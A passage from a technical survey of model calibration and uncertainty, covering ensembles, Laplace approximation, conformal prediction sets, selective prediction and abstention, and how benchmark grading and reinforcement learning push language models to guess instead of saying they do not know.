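The early-copy method depends on a pattern that Xie and colleagues observed in several kinds of network. The ECE is lowest early in training and then rises, while accuracy keeps improving slightly. They give figures for two language models during fine-tuning on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Model | Accuracy, early | Accuracy, late | ECE, early | ECE, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
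| Llama3-8B | 93.0% | 93.4% | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 95.3% | 96.7% | 0.024 | 0.031 |

SciQ's test and validation sets each have 1,000 questions, so Llama3-8B's gain amounts to four questions and could be due to chance, while the model's ECE more than doubled. Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, answered 14 more questions correctly, and its ECE rose by only about a third.

Choosing when to stop training can therefore involve a trade-off, as it did for the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues followed. But an engineer can keep the late model and lower its confidence with temperature scaling. The early model is better only if the late model has also become worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this in a two-class problem.

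The early-copy method also trades some accuracy for better calibration. When Xie and colleagues used a late copy of ResNet-50 as the reference on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 78.1% and the ECE was 0.062. With an early copy, accuracy was 77.7% and the ECE was 0.013.

### Averaging over models

Instead of changing the loss, an engineer can average the probabilities from several versions of a model. If θ₁ to θ_S are S sets of weights, the averaged prediction for an input x is

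$$\bar p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y\mid x,\theta_s).$$

In Bayesian terms, many sets of weights are plausible given the training data, and a prediction should average over all of them in proportion to how plausible they are. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network, so practical methods average over a few sets of weights and differ in how they choose them.

A deep ensemble trains the same network several times from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one training run. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in a network at each training step. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs each input through the network several times and averages the results. The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network and places a bell-shaped distribution around its weights. The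 distribution is narrow in directions where a small change would spoil the fit to the data and wide elsewhere. The method then draws sets of weights from this distribution. SWAG, one of the methods in the VOLTA comparison, fits a similar distribution to the weights the network passes through late in training.

Averaging improves predictions because different models make different mistakes. For a yes-or-no event with outcome y, the squared error of the average satisfies

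$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (p_s-y)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_s (p_s-\bar p)^2.$$

The first sum is the average error of the individual models, and the second measures how much they disagree. Suppose three models examine a melanoma and estimate the probability that it is melanoma as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors average 0.22, and the disagreement is 0.06. The averaged probability is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. The average gives the right answer even though the third model is wrong.

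The Brier score of the models' averaged prediction is never worse than the average of their individual Brier scores. Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three models assign probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1 to a melanoma that is present, two of them are right at a threshold of 0.5, but their average of 0.4 is wrong. Averaging raises accuracy when the models are right more often than not and their errors fall on different inputs.

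Averaging also lowers confidence, because the top probability in the averaged prediction can't exceed the average of the members' top probabilities. This corrects for overconfidence in the members. If the members are already well calibrated, the ensemble tends to be underconfident, because its accuracy rises while its confidence falls.

### Accuracy and computing time

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for methods of this kind and tests several of them on ImageNet with ViT-B-16, a Vision Transformer. The deep ensemble in these tests had three members.

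| Method | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.67% | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.19% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Deep ensemble with temperature scaling | 82.19% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Packed ensemble | 79.23% | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| MIMO | 80.59% | 0.27 | 0.02 |

(The published table labels the ECE as a percentage, but an ECE of 0.01% would be smaller than the sampling error on about 49,500 test images, so the values must be fractions.)

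The deep ensemble gained 1.5 points of accuracy. If its members had made their errors independently, at least two of the three would have been right on about 90% of the images. The actual figure was 82%, so the three networks mostly fail on the same images. The ensemble's ECE was higher than the single model's, probably because the ensemble was underconfident. If its members resemble the single model, their average confidence is close to 81%, and the ensemble's average confidence can't be higher than that. Temperature scaling brought the ECE back to 0.01 without affecting the gain in accuracy.

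Three Vision Transformers take three times as long to train as one and need three times as much computation for each image. Packed ensembles and MIMO are designed to avoid this by fitting several small networks inside one of roughly the original size. Here packed ensembles were 1.4 points less accurate than the single model, and MIMO was 0.1 points less accurate.

Lafage and colleagues also labelled every pixel in synthetic street scenes, using ensembles of four models and, separately, ten passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The table shows those results next to the number of arithmetic operations each method needed, relative to a single model, in a separate test on time series.

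| Method | Pixel accuracy | ECE | Operations, relative to one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 93.59% | 0.005 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.29% | 0.016 | 4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.62% | 0.015 | 10 |
| BatchEnsemble | 92.06% | 0.027 | 4 |
| Packed ensemble | 93.65% | 0.019 | 1.01 |

Monte Carlo dropout needed ten times the computation of a single model and lost a point of accuracy. The formula for squared error suggests why. Switching off units makes each pass less accurate, and averaging recovers less because predictions from the same trained network differ less than those from separately trained networks. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) reached a similar conclusion for a wider range of methods. It measured how many independently trained networks an ensemble would need to match each method. Most of the popular methods averaged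 dozens of predictions but did no better than an ensemble of a few networks, though many of them need only one training run.

BatchEnsemble's members share one set of weights, which each member rescales in its own way. This saves memory, but each input still has to pass through every member. The method lost 1.5 points on the street scenes, but *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that on tabular data and time series it estimated uncertainty as well as deep ensembles while taking less time to train and run, and clearly beat Monte Carlo dropout. An engineer can't assume that a lightweight ensemble that works on one kind of data will work on another.

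Even full ensembles sometimes lose accuracy. Lafage and colleagues' deep ensemble was less accurate than the single model on several of the time-series datasets, including CricketY, where accuracy fell from 87.3% to 85.2%.

A related technique, test-time augmentation, uses one model and averages its predictions over altered copies of the input, such as crops and reflections. It was surprisingly effective in the 2020 study, but in the ImageNet tests of Lafage and colleagues it reduced accuracy from 80.7% to 75.1% and raised the ECE to 0.24. The choice of alterations may explain the difference, since a crop can remove the object the model is supposed to recognise.

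### A trade-off in a diffusion language model

Averaging has a less predictable effect when a model's early choices shape its later ones. *Bayesian Entropy-Based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (Jiang and Park, 2026) applies averaging to a masked diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step the model chooses which blanks to fill, and it cannot revise them later. It usually fills every blank where its confidence exceeds a threshold.

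Jiang and Park use a form of the Laplace approximation. They draw ten slightly altered versions of the last layer or last few layers and average the ten sets of probabilities. They then count the blanks whose averaged confidence exceeds the threshold and fill that many, starting with those whose averaged probabilities are most concentrated on a few words. Lowering the prior precision λ weakens the prior and allows larger alterations.

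The model was Dream, which has seven billion parameters, and one of the tests was MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems. With one altered layer, Jiang and Park highlight two results:

| λ | Confidence threshold | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.85 | 59.0% | 0.223 |
| 200 | 0.90 | 58.4% | 0.147 |

With the second setting, the ECE is a third lower and the model solves three fewer problems. The two settings differ in both λ and the threshold, so these results alone don't show which of them improved calibration. A wider set of trials on the first 128 problems suggests it was λ. With one altered layer and the threshold fixed at 0.85, lowering λ from 500 to 200 reduced the ECE from 0.258 to 0.164. Keeping λ at 200 and raising the threshold to 0.90 increased the ECE to 0.193.

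The figures in the table are also somewhat better than the averages over three runs with the same values of λ and the threshold. In those runs, the first setting averaged 57.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.235, and the second averaged 56.7% with 0.163. The usual rule, without averaging, scored 57.6% with 0.292. The second setting nearly halved the ECE and lost an average of 0.9 points of accuracy, less than the standard deviation of its accuracy across the three runs.

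Lowering λ further cost much more. The trials on 128 problems gave the following results at a threshold of 0.85.

| λ | Accuracy, one layer | ECE | Accuracy, four layers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 57.8% | 0.276 | 58.6% | 0.269 |
| 500 | 57.8% | 0.258 | 58.6% | 0.234 |
| 200 | 57.0% | 0.164 | 46.1% | 0.050 |
| 100 | 34.4% | 0.084 | 0.0% | 0.387 |

Down to λ = 200 with one layer, calibration improved and the model solved at most one fewer problem. Beyond that, the alterations damaged the model. The lowest ECE in the table, 0.050, came with a loss of more than 12 points, and at λ = 100 with four layers the model solved no problems. An engineer who chose the setting with the lowest ECE would have ended up with a model much worse at programming.

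The method also takes longer. On HumanEval, another set of programming problems, the usual rule took 13.4 minutes. Averaging took 17 to 22 minutes with one altered layer and 29 to 53 with four. Even with ten versions of the model, the time increases by much less than tenfold because the unaltered layers run only once per step.

Results varied between tasks and models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranking the blanks the same way without averaging gave 78.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.071. The more accurate of the two averaging settings gave 78.0% and 0.072, so that setting's improvement over the usual rule probably came from the ranking rather than the averaging. On LLaDA, a second diffusion model, averaging lowered accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems from 38.0% to 35.4% and slightly worsened the ECE.

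Jiang and Park compared their method only with other ways of choosing which blanks to fill. They could also have kept the usual rule and used problems with known solutions to adjust the confidence attached to each finished program. This would leave every program, and therefore the 57.6% accuracy, unchanged. Until someone tests that alternative, the trade-off in their results can be attributed only to their method, and good calibration in such models may not require it.

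### Comparing different architectures

Researchers have also asked whether more accurate models tend to be better or worse calibrated. Ray and Srivastava cite a 2021 comparison by Minderer and colleagues, which found that two then-new designs, MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, combined high accuracy with good calibration. Hekler and colleagues' comparison of ConvNeXt with the Vision Transformer showed that the pattern was less favourable by 2025.

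The results for ordinary networks in the study by Xie and colleagues show how much the answer depends on the test. These networks all used cross-entropy, with no added calibration method.

| Network | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 0.034 | 76.8% | 0.092 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.7% | 0.029 | 76.1% | 0.084 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.8% | 0.033 | 78.2% | 0.090 |
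| Wide-ResNet-26-10 | 95.8% | 0.025 | 79.6% | 0.054 |
| ViT-B/32 | 97.8% | 0.019 | 87.6% | 0.096 |

The same network is the most accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it has the lowest ECE on CIFAR-10 and the highest on CIFAR-100.

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern on CIFAR-10. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its error rate. For ViT-B/32, that limit is 2.2 percentage points. If its ECE of 0.019 (1.9 points) is mainly overconfidence, the model is nearly as overconfident as it could be. ResNet-50 has a higher ECE, 0.034, but is further from its limit of 5.4 points.

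Such a correlation can't show how much a technique lowers accuracy, because the networks differ in many other ways. For example, ViT-B/32 was trained on ImageNet before CIFAR, while the others were not. Adding a technique to a single network can even produce the opposite pattern. Across architectures on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy goes with a lower ECE, but when Xie and colleagues applied their early-copy method to ViT-B/32 on the same dataset, both fell, ECE from 0.019 to 0.005 and accuracy from 97.8% to 97.4%.

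## Prediction sets and abstention

When an answer is doubtful, a system can return several candidate answers, or abstain and pass the input to a person, instead of giving one answer with low confidence. Both approaches work with an existing model without changing its weights. Returning several candidates does not lower headline accuracy if the system still marks the most probable one, but abstaining lowers it whenever the withheld answer was right.

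### How split conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed it in the late 1990s. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs only a trained model and a calibration set. The following steps apply it to the skin-lesion classifier, using 99 labelled images.

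1. The engineer gives each calibration image a score that is high when the model did badly on it. The simplest score is 1 minus the probability of the true class, so a melanoma to which the model gave a probability of 0.3 scores 0.7.
2. The engineer sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new image, the system works out what each class would score if it were the true one, and returns every class that scores 0.85 or less. Here that means every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

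For a lesion with probabilities of 0.7 for "mole", 0.2 for "melanoma" and 0.1 for "wart", the system returns "mole or melanoma". If the probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, it returns only "mole".

With n calibration examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

For n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 90. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, write the same rule as a quantile at the level (1 − α)(1 + 1/n). For a 95% target, the engineer needs at least 19 calibration examples. With fewer, k is larger than n, and only the set of all classes is guaranteed to meet the target.

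Set coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains the right answer. Split conformal prediction guarantees that

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where C(X) is the set for a new input X, and Y is its true class. The proof only requires counting. Add the new image's score for its true class to the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In that case it is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the true class. Using the 89th smallest calibration score would give 89%.

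The coverage guarantee requires exchangeable data, such as random draws from a single source. Images from a new scanner are not exchangeable with images from the old one, so the guarantee no longer applies. The proof assumes nothing about the quality of the model. A three-class classifier that always gave each class a probability of one third would satisfy the guarantee by returning all three classes every time. *DANCE* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds for black-box models and for calibration sets of limited size.

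The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. With 99 calibration images, set coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky engineer could end up with 85%. With 20,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.2 points.

If a model predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error, and the set becomes an interval. *Quantifying and Improving Adaptivity in Conformal Prediction through Input Transformations* (Jang and Lee, 2025) includes predictions of eyesight from retinal photographs. If the 90th smallest of 99 calibration errors were 0.2, the system would report each prediction plus or minus 0.2. Dividing each error by the model's estimate of its spread gives wider intervals to patients whose predictions are less certain.

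### Larger sets instead of lost accuracy

Conformal prediction doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the most probable class stays the same. With the simplest score, every non-empty set contains that class. A system that lists it first therefore keeps its original accuracy, and a weaker model needs larger sets to meet the guarantee. Jang and Lee measured set sizes on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using 20,000 calibration images. The table gives the average number of labels per set for three of their models: ResNet18, a small network; the larger ResNet50; and ViT-H-14, a very large Vision Transformer.

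| Model | Accuracy | Labels, 80% target | Labels, 90% target | Labels, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 69.9% | 1.50 | 3.66 | 9.14 |
| ResNet50 | 80.8% | 0.98 | 1.47 | 2.59 |
| ViT-H-14 | 88.5% | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Raising the target from 90% to 95% makes ResNet18's sets two and a half times as large, but makes ViT-H-14's only about a quarter larger.

In the 80% column, two models average less than one label per image, so some of their sets must be empty. ViT-H-14 classifies 88.5% of images correctly, so the procedure has to discard correct answers to bring set coverage down to 80%, and it returns an empty set for at least 15% of the images. An engineer can avoid empty sets by setting the target above the model's accuracy or by always including the most probable class.

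The average set size can also mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that a person may have to check a set with two labels, so the share of sets with more than one label can matter more than the average. They compared several ways of building sets for ResNet152-v2, another ImageNet network, at a 95% target.

| Method | Set coverage | Average labels | Sets with more than one label |
|---|---|---|---|
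| Add classes until the stated probabilities total 95% | 96.8% | 45.0 | 46.0% |
| Conformal, simplest score | 95.0% | 2.3 | 46.6% |
| Conformal, fewest sets with several labels | 94.9% | 249.5 | 24.9% |
| Conformal, compromise score | 95.0% | 2.5 | 37.0% |

The method in the first row uses the model's probabilities directly, without a calibration set, and produces very large sets. The method that minimises the number of sets with several labels returns all 1,000 labels for about a quarter of the images and one label for the rest. Wang and colleagues' compromise score penalises both the average set size and any set with more than one label. It cuts the share of sets with more than one label by almost ten percentage points and adds 0.2 labels to the average size.

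The 95% guarantee applies to all the prediction sets together, so a set with one label may be right less than 95% of the time. With the simplest score, about 53% of ResNet152-v2's sets have one label. If all the misses fell among them, the error rate on those sets would be 5% divided by 0.53, or about 9%.

Set size depends on more than accuracy. Another common score, APS, adds up the class probabilities from the most probable class down to the true one. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) reports an average APS set size of 4.09 labels at a 95% target for a ResNet50 with 76.1% accuracy. Jang and Lee's version of ResNet50 was nearly five points more accurate, but its APS sets averaged 80.43 labels. Most of the difference is probably because some training procedures leave tiny probabilities on hundreds of wrong classes, and APS includes these in its sum. The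 simplest score leaves them out, and its sets averaged only 2.59 labels for Jang and Lee's model.

### When the average hides a group

Prediction sets can have 90% coverage overall but much lower coverage for some groups. Suppose 90% of a clinic's patients have light skin and 10% have dark skin. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 95% of the light-skinned patients and 45% of the dark-skinned ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%. The sets meet the 90% guarantee even though they omit the right diagnosis for most dark-skinned patients.

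Jang and Lee tested for this problem across easy and hard images. They added slight random noise to each image and measured how much the model's probabilities changed, treating a large change as a sign of difficulty. They sorted 20,000 test images by difficulty into 50 equal-sized groups and recorded the largest gap between any group's set coverage and the 90% target.

| Method | ResNet18, labels | Worst gap | ViT-H-14, labels | Worst gap |
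|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, simplest score | 3.66 | 19.2 points | 1.03 | 43.0 points |
| One threshold, APS | 13.82 | 4.0 points | 6.08 | 4.3 points |
| Separate thresholds, simplest score | 7.15 | 6.0 points | 1.30 | 4.3 points |

In ViT-H-14's worst group, the prediction sets contained the right label for only about 47% of the images, against a target of 90%. The 43-point gap must be a shortfall because coverage can't exceed 100%. The more accurate model did worse here because a single threshold produced sets with only one label for nearly every image, including images on which its top answer was often wrong.

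Jang and Lee largely solved the problem by also sorting the calibration images by difficulty and computing a separate threshold for each group. The remaining gap of 4.3 points for ViT-H-14 is about what chance would produce with 400 test images per group. Its sets grew from an average of 1.03 labels to 1.30, far fewer than APS needed for the same result, while ResNet18's sets nearly doubled in size.

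The test somewhat favours this method, because Jang and Lee used the same measure of difficulty to set the thresholds and to check them. Separate thresholds protect only the groups the engineer has defined. Dark-skinned patients might be spread across several difficulty groups and still have low set coverage in each.

### Withholding answers

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) credits the idea to Chow's 1957 work. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that determines whether to release it. A language model can use the same method to decline questions. The share of inputs answered is the answer rate, which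 the literature calls coverage, although it is unrelated to set coverage.

Suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 inputs. It withholds the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, 90 of which are wrong. The other 800 answers include 740 right ones and 60 wrong ones, so accuracy on answered inputs rises from 85% to 92.5%. But the model has also withheld 110 right answers, and headline accuracy falls to 74%. In general,

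$$\text{headline accuracy} = \text{answer rate} \times \text{accuracy on answered inputs},$$

which here is 0.8 × 92.5% = 74%.

If people handle the 200 withheld inputs and are right 95% of the time, they answer 190 correctly, and the whole system reaches 93% accuracy. The model would have been right on 110 of the 200, so using people improves on the model alone as long as they are right on more than 55% of the withheld inputs. People may be less accurate on these inputs than they usually are, since inputs that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

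The benefit depends on how many of the model's errors are among the withheld answers. The next table varies only how well confidence ranks the answers. The model still gets 850 answers right, 200 inputs are still withheld, and the people are still 95% accurate.

| Ranking by confidence | Errors withheld | Accuracy on answered inputs | Headline accuracy | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than chance | 30 | 85% | 68% | 87% |
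| As in the example | 90 | 92.5% | 74% | 93% |
| Perfect | 150 | 100% | 80% | 99% |

Rabanser and Papernot give a formula for the best accuracy a model can achieve by abstaining. If its accuracy on all inputs is a and it answers a share c of them, the best possible accuracy on the answered inputs is 100% when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. Real models usually can't reach this limit. For example, if a mole and a melanoma look identical, no confidence score can rank the right answer above the wrong one.

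### Error rate against answer rate

Moving the threshold traces a curve of error rate against answer rate. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives several points on this curve for an image classifier that made 708 errors on 10,000 test images. The score is entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The headline accuracies in the last column follow from the error counts.

| Answer rate | Errors among answered inputs | Error rate | Headline accuracy |
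|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 708 | 7.1% | 92.9% |
| 90% | 281 | 3.1% | 87.2% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.2% | 79.0% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.6% | 69.6% |
| 50% | 8 | 0.2% | 49.9% |

Abstaining more often brings diminishing returns. Withholding the least certain 1,000 answers removes 427 errors and 573 right answers. The next 1,000 contain 183 errors, and the 1,000 after that contain only 55, so in this third group the system gives up about 17 right answers for each error it avoids. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how much it costs to have a person handle the input.

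*ShiftGuard* also includes a score that combines three signals, including the distance between an image's internal representation and those of known examples. The classifier and its 708 errors stay the same, so only the ranking of its answers differs. When the model answered 80% of the time, the combined score let through 171 errors, compared with 98 for entropy. At 90%, the two were almost equal, with 286 and 281. The extra signals did the most harm among the most trusted answers, which users are least likely to check.

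An engineer usually starts with a permitted error rate and has to find the threshold that meets it. In *ShiftGuard*, a procedure with 1,000 calibration images and a 5% error limit answered 84.8% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05%. The curve suggests that the model could have answered about 95% of the images within the limit. The procedure was cautious because it chose among 315 possible rules while keeping the error bound valid for all of them at once. This caution reduced headline accuracy to 83.1%. Other procedures are less conservative, including conformal risk control, which *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) applies to the same problem on ImageNet.

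### Calibration does not ensure a good ranking

Perfectly calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. If the model in the 1,000-input example assigned 85% confidence to every answer, it could only withhold answers at random, as in the first row of the table of rankings.

Conversely, a badly calibrated model can rank its errors well, as the earlier comparison of four sets of confidences showed. The ICLR Blogposts piece shows that transforming the scores without changing their order does not affect the best achievable result, provided the engineer has labelled data for setting the threshold. Calibration helps mainly when the engineer has no such data.

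Adjusting the confidences after training therefore does little for abstention. Temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are three or more classes, as an earlier example showed, but according to *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) the change is rarely large enough to matter. Some changes to training may make the ranking worse. The ICLR Blogposts piece cites research in which label smoothing improved calibration but made confidence less useful for detecting errors.

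Rabanser and Papernot recommend improving the ranking by combining several models or by using more information about how the model represents each input. The combined score in *ShiftGuard* shows that adding information about the input can also make the ranking worse, so an engineer needs to compare the curves on held-out data.

### A benchmark on ImageNet

Lafage and colleagues measured selective prediction in the same ImageNet tests that compared a single Vision Transformer with several kinds of ensemble. They report the highest answer rate at which the error rate is 5%, and the error rate when the model answers 80% of inputs. The headline accuracies below are calculated from the answer rates they report.

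| Method | Accuracy with no abstention | Answer rate at 5% error | Headline accuracy at that rate | Error rate at 80% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 80.7% | 64.2% | 60.9% | 9.8% |
| Single model with temperature scaling | 80.7% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 9.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2% | 67.6% | 64.2% | 8.5% |
| MIMO | 80.6% | 65.7% | 62.4% | 9.6% |
| Packed ensemble | 79.2% | 62.0% | 58.9% | 10.9% |

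To reduce its error rate from 19.3% to 5%, the single model had to withhold more than a third of its answers, and its headline accuracy fell by almost 20 points. With a perfect ranking, it could have answered 85% of the inputs at a 5% error rate. Temperature scaling raised the answer rate by 0.05 points, and the deep ensemble raised it by 3.4 points.

The ensemble is also more accurate, so this gain does not show how much better it ranks its errors. The usual summary of the whole curve, the area under it, has the same problem. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) points out that a more accurate model gets a lower (better) area even if its ranking is no better. One way to separate the two effects is to subtract the area that a perfect ranking would give. For a model with accuracy a, Rabanser and Papernot's formula implies that this is

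$$(1-a) + a\ln a.$$

| Method | Area under the curve | Area with a perfect ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 5.00% | 2.00% | 3.00% |
| Deep ensemble | 4.44% | 1.69% | 2.75% |
| MIMO | 4.84% | 2.02% | 2.82% |
| Packed ensemble | 5.48% | 2.32% | 3.16% |

The deep ensemble's area is 0.56 points lower than the single model's, and a little over half of that difference comes from its higher accuracy. MIMO is slightly less accurate than the single model but ranks its errors better, so it can answer more inputs at a 5% error rate.

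Test-time augmentation did worst. Its error rate rose from 24.9% with no abstention to 25.4% when it answered 80% of the images, because the answers it withheld were right slightly more often than the ones it gave. Abstaining also reduced headline accuracy from 75.1% to 59.7%.

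## Language models that can say they do not know

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know". Headline accuracy counts this as not correct, so developers who train and select models for it encourage guessing. A grader can remove this incentive by penalising wrong answers. Developers can also train a model to state how confident it is in each answer, which has improved calibration in several experiments, usually with a small loss of accuracy.

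### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students sitting an exam. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If an answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A model that guesses the birthdays of 3,650 strangers will get about ten right and outscore a model that answers "I don't know" every time, although it makes about 3,640 false statements.

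Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, which uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale. Judging by its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

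Researchers have built separate benchmarks for hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that these have little influence while the main benchmarks reward guessing, because a model that abstains when unsure will rank lower on nearly all the others. They support this with a proof about incentives and a survey of benchmarks. They did not retrain a model under different grading and measure the difference, so their work does not show how much guessing the benchmarks cause.

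### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should answer when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstain otherwise. The table shows the effect on an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

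| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

Some school exams have long deducted points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the confidence threshold for answering in every question's instructions, and doing so in the main benchmarks instead of in new ones. If the threshold is hidden, the ranking depends on a number that developers had to guess, because heavier penalties favor more cautious models. Stating the threshold lets a single model adapt to it. Testers can then ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model abstains more often, and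 errs less often, as the threshold rises.

With a stated threshold, the ability to abstain also need not lower a model's headline accuracy. At t = 0 the instructions are to give a best guess, so a model that follows them has the same headline accuracy as one that never abstains. It loses correct answers only when a user asks for a higher threshold.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's 2025 post *Why language models hallucinate*, which accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table are derived from the published figures.

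| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions at t = 0.5 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. At any threshold t above about 0.04, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher. At t = 0.5, both models score below zero, so a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat them. That comparison is somewhat unfair to gpt-5-thinking-mini, which was not told the threshold and so could not adjust its answers to it.

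Measuring how much accuracy gpt-5-thinking-mini loses by abstaining requires comparing it with the same model made to answer every question. The two-point difference from o4-mini does not measure this, because o4-mini is an older model and differs in other ways. If gpt-5-thinking-mini had answered the questions it declined and got 10% of them right, its headline accuracy would have been 27%, about five points higher. Getting 4% of them right would have been enough to overtake o4-mini.

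Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may abstain more or less often. Stating a threshold may not be enough, because a model has to estimate its own chances well to follow it. Khaitan and colleagues in effect gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra a threshold of 0.5 for choosing conjectures, and it settled only about 10% of those it chose. However, open conjectures are much harder than short factual questions, and failing to settle one is not the same as giving a false answer.

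### How reinforcement learning affects confidence

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, usually by minimising cross-entropy. Kalai and colleagues show that this training favours a basic form of calibration. If the model gives likely passages systematically too much or too little probability, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, so training tends to remove the error.

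A calibrated model can still produce falsehoods. If the training text does not contain a person's birthday, the model can do no better than spread its probability over all 365 days, so a date it writes will be wrong 364 times in 365. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The share that appears once indicates how many other birthdays the text has missed.

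Developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model attempts each question several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The reward does not depend on the model's confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

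Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and had it write a confidence with each answer. Accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The lower ECE does not show that calibration improved, because a model with 63.0% accuracy that claimed to be certain of every answer would also have an ECE of 0.37. Nearly all the trained model's stated confidences were between 90% and 100%, and they separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

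On six other question sets, which the model had not trained on, accuracy barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On CommonsenseQA, the model looked well calibrated only because its uniformly high confidence happened to match its accuracy of about 90%.

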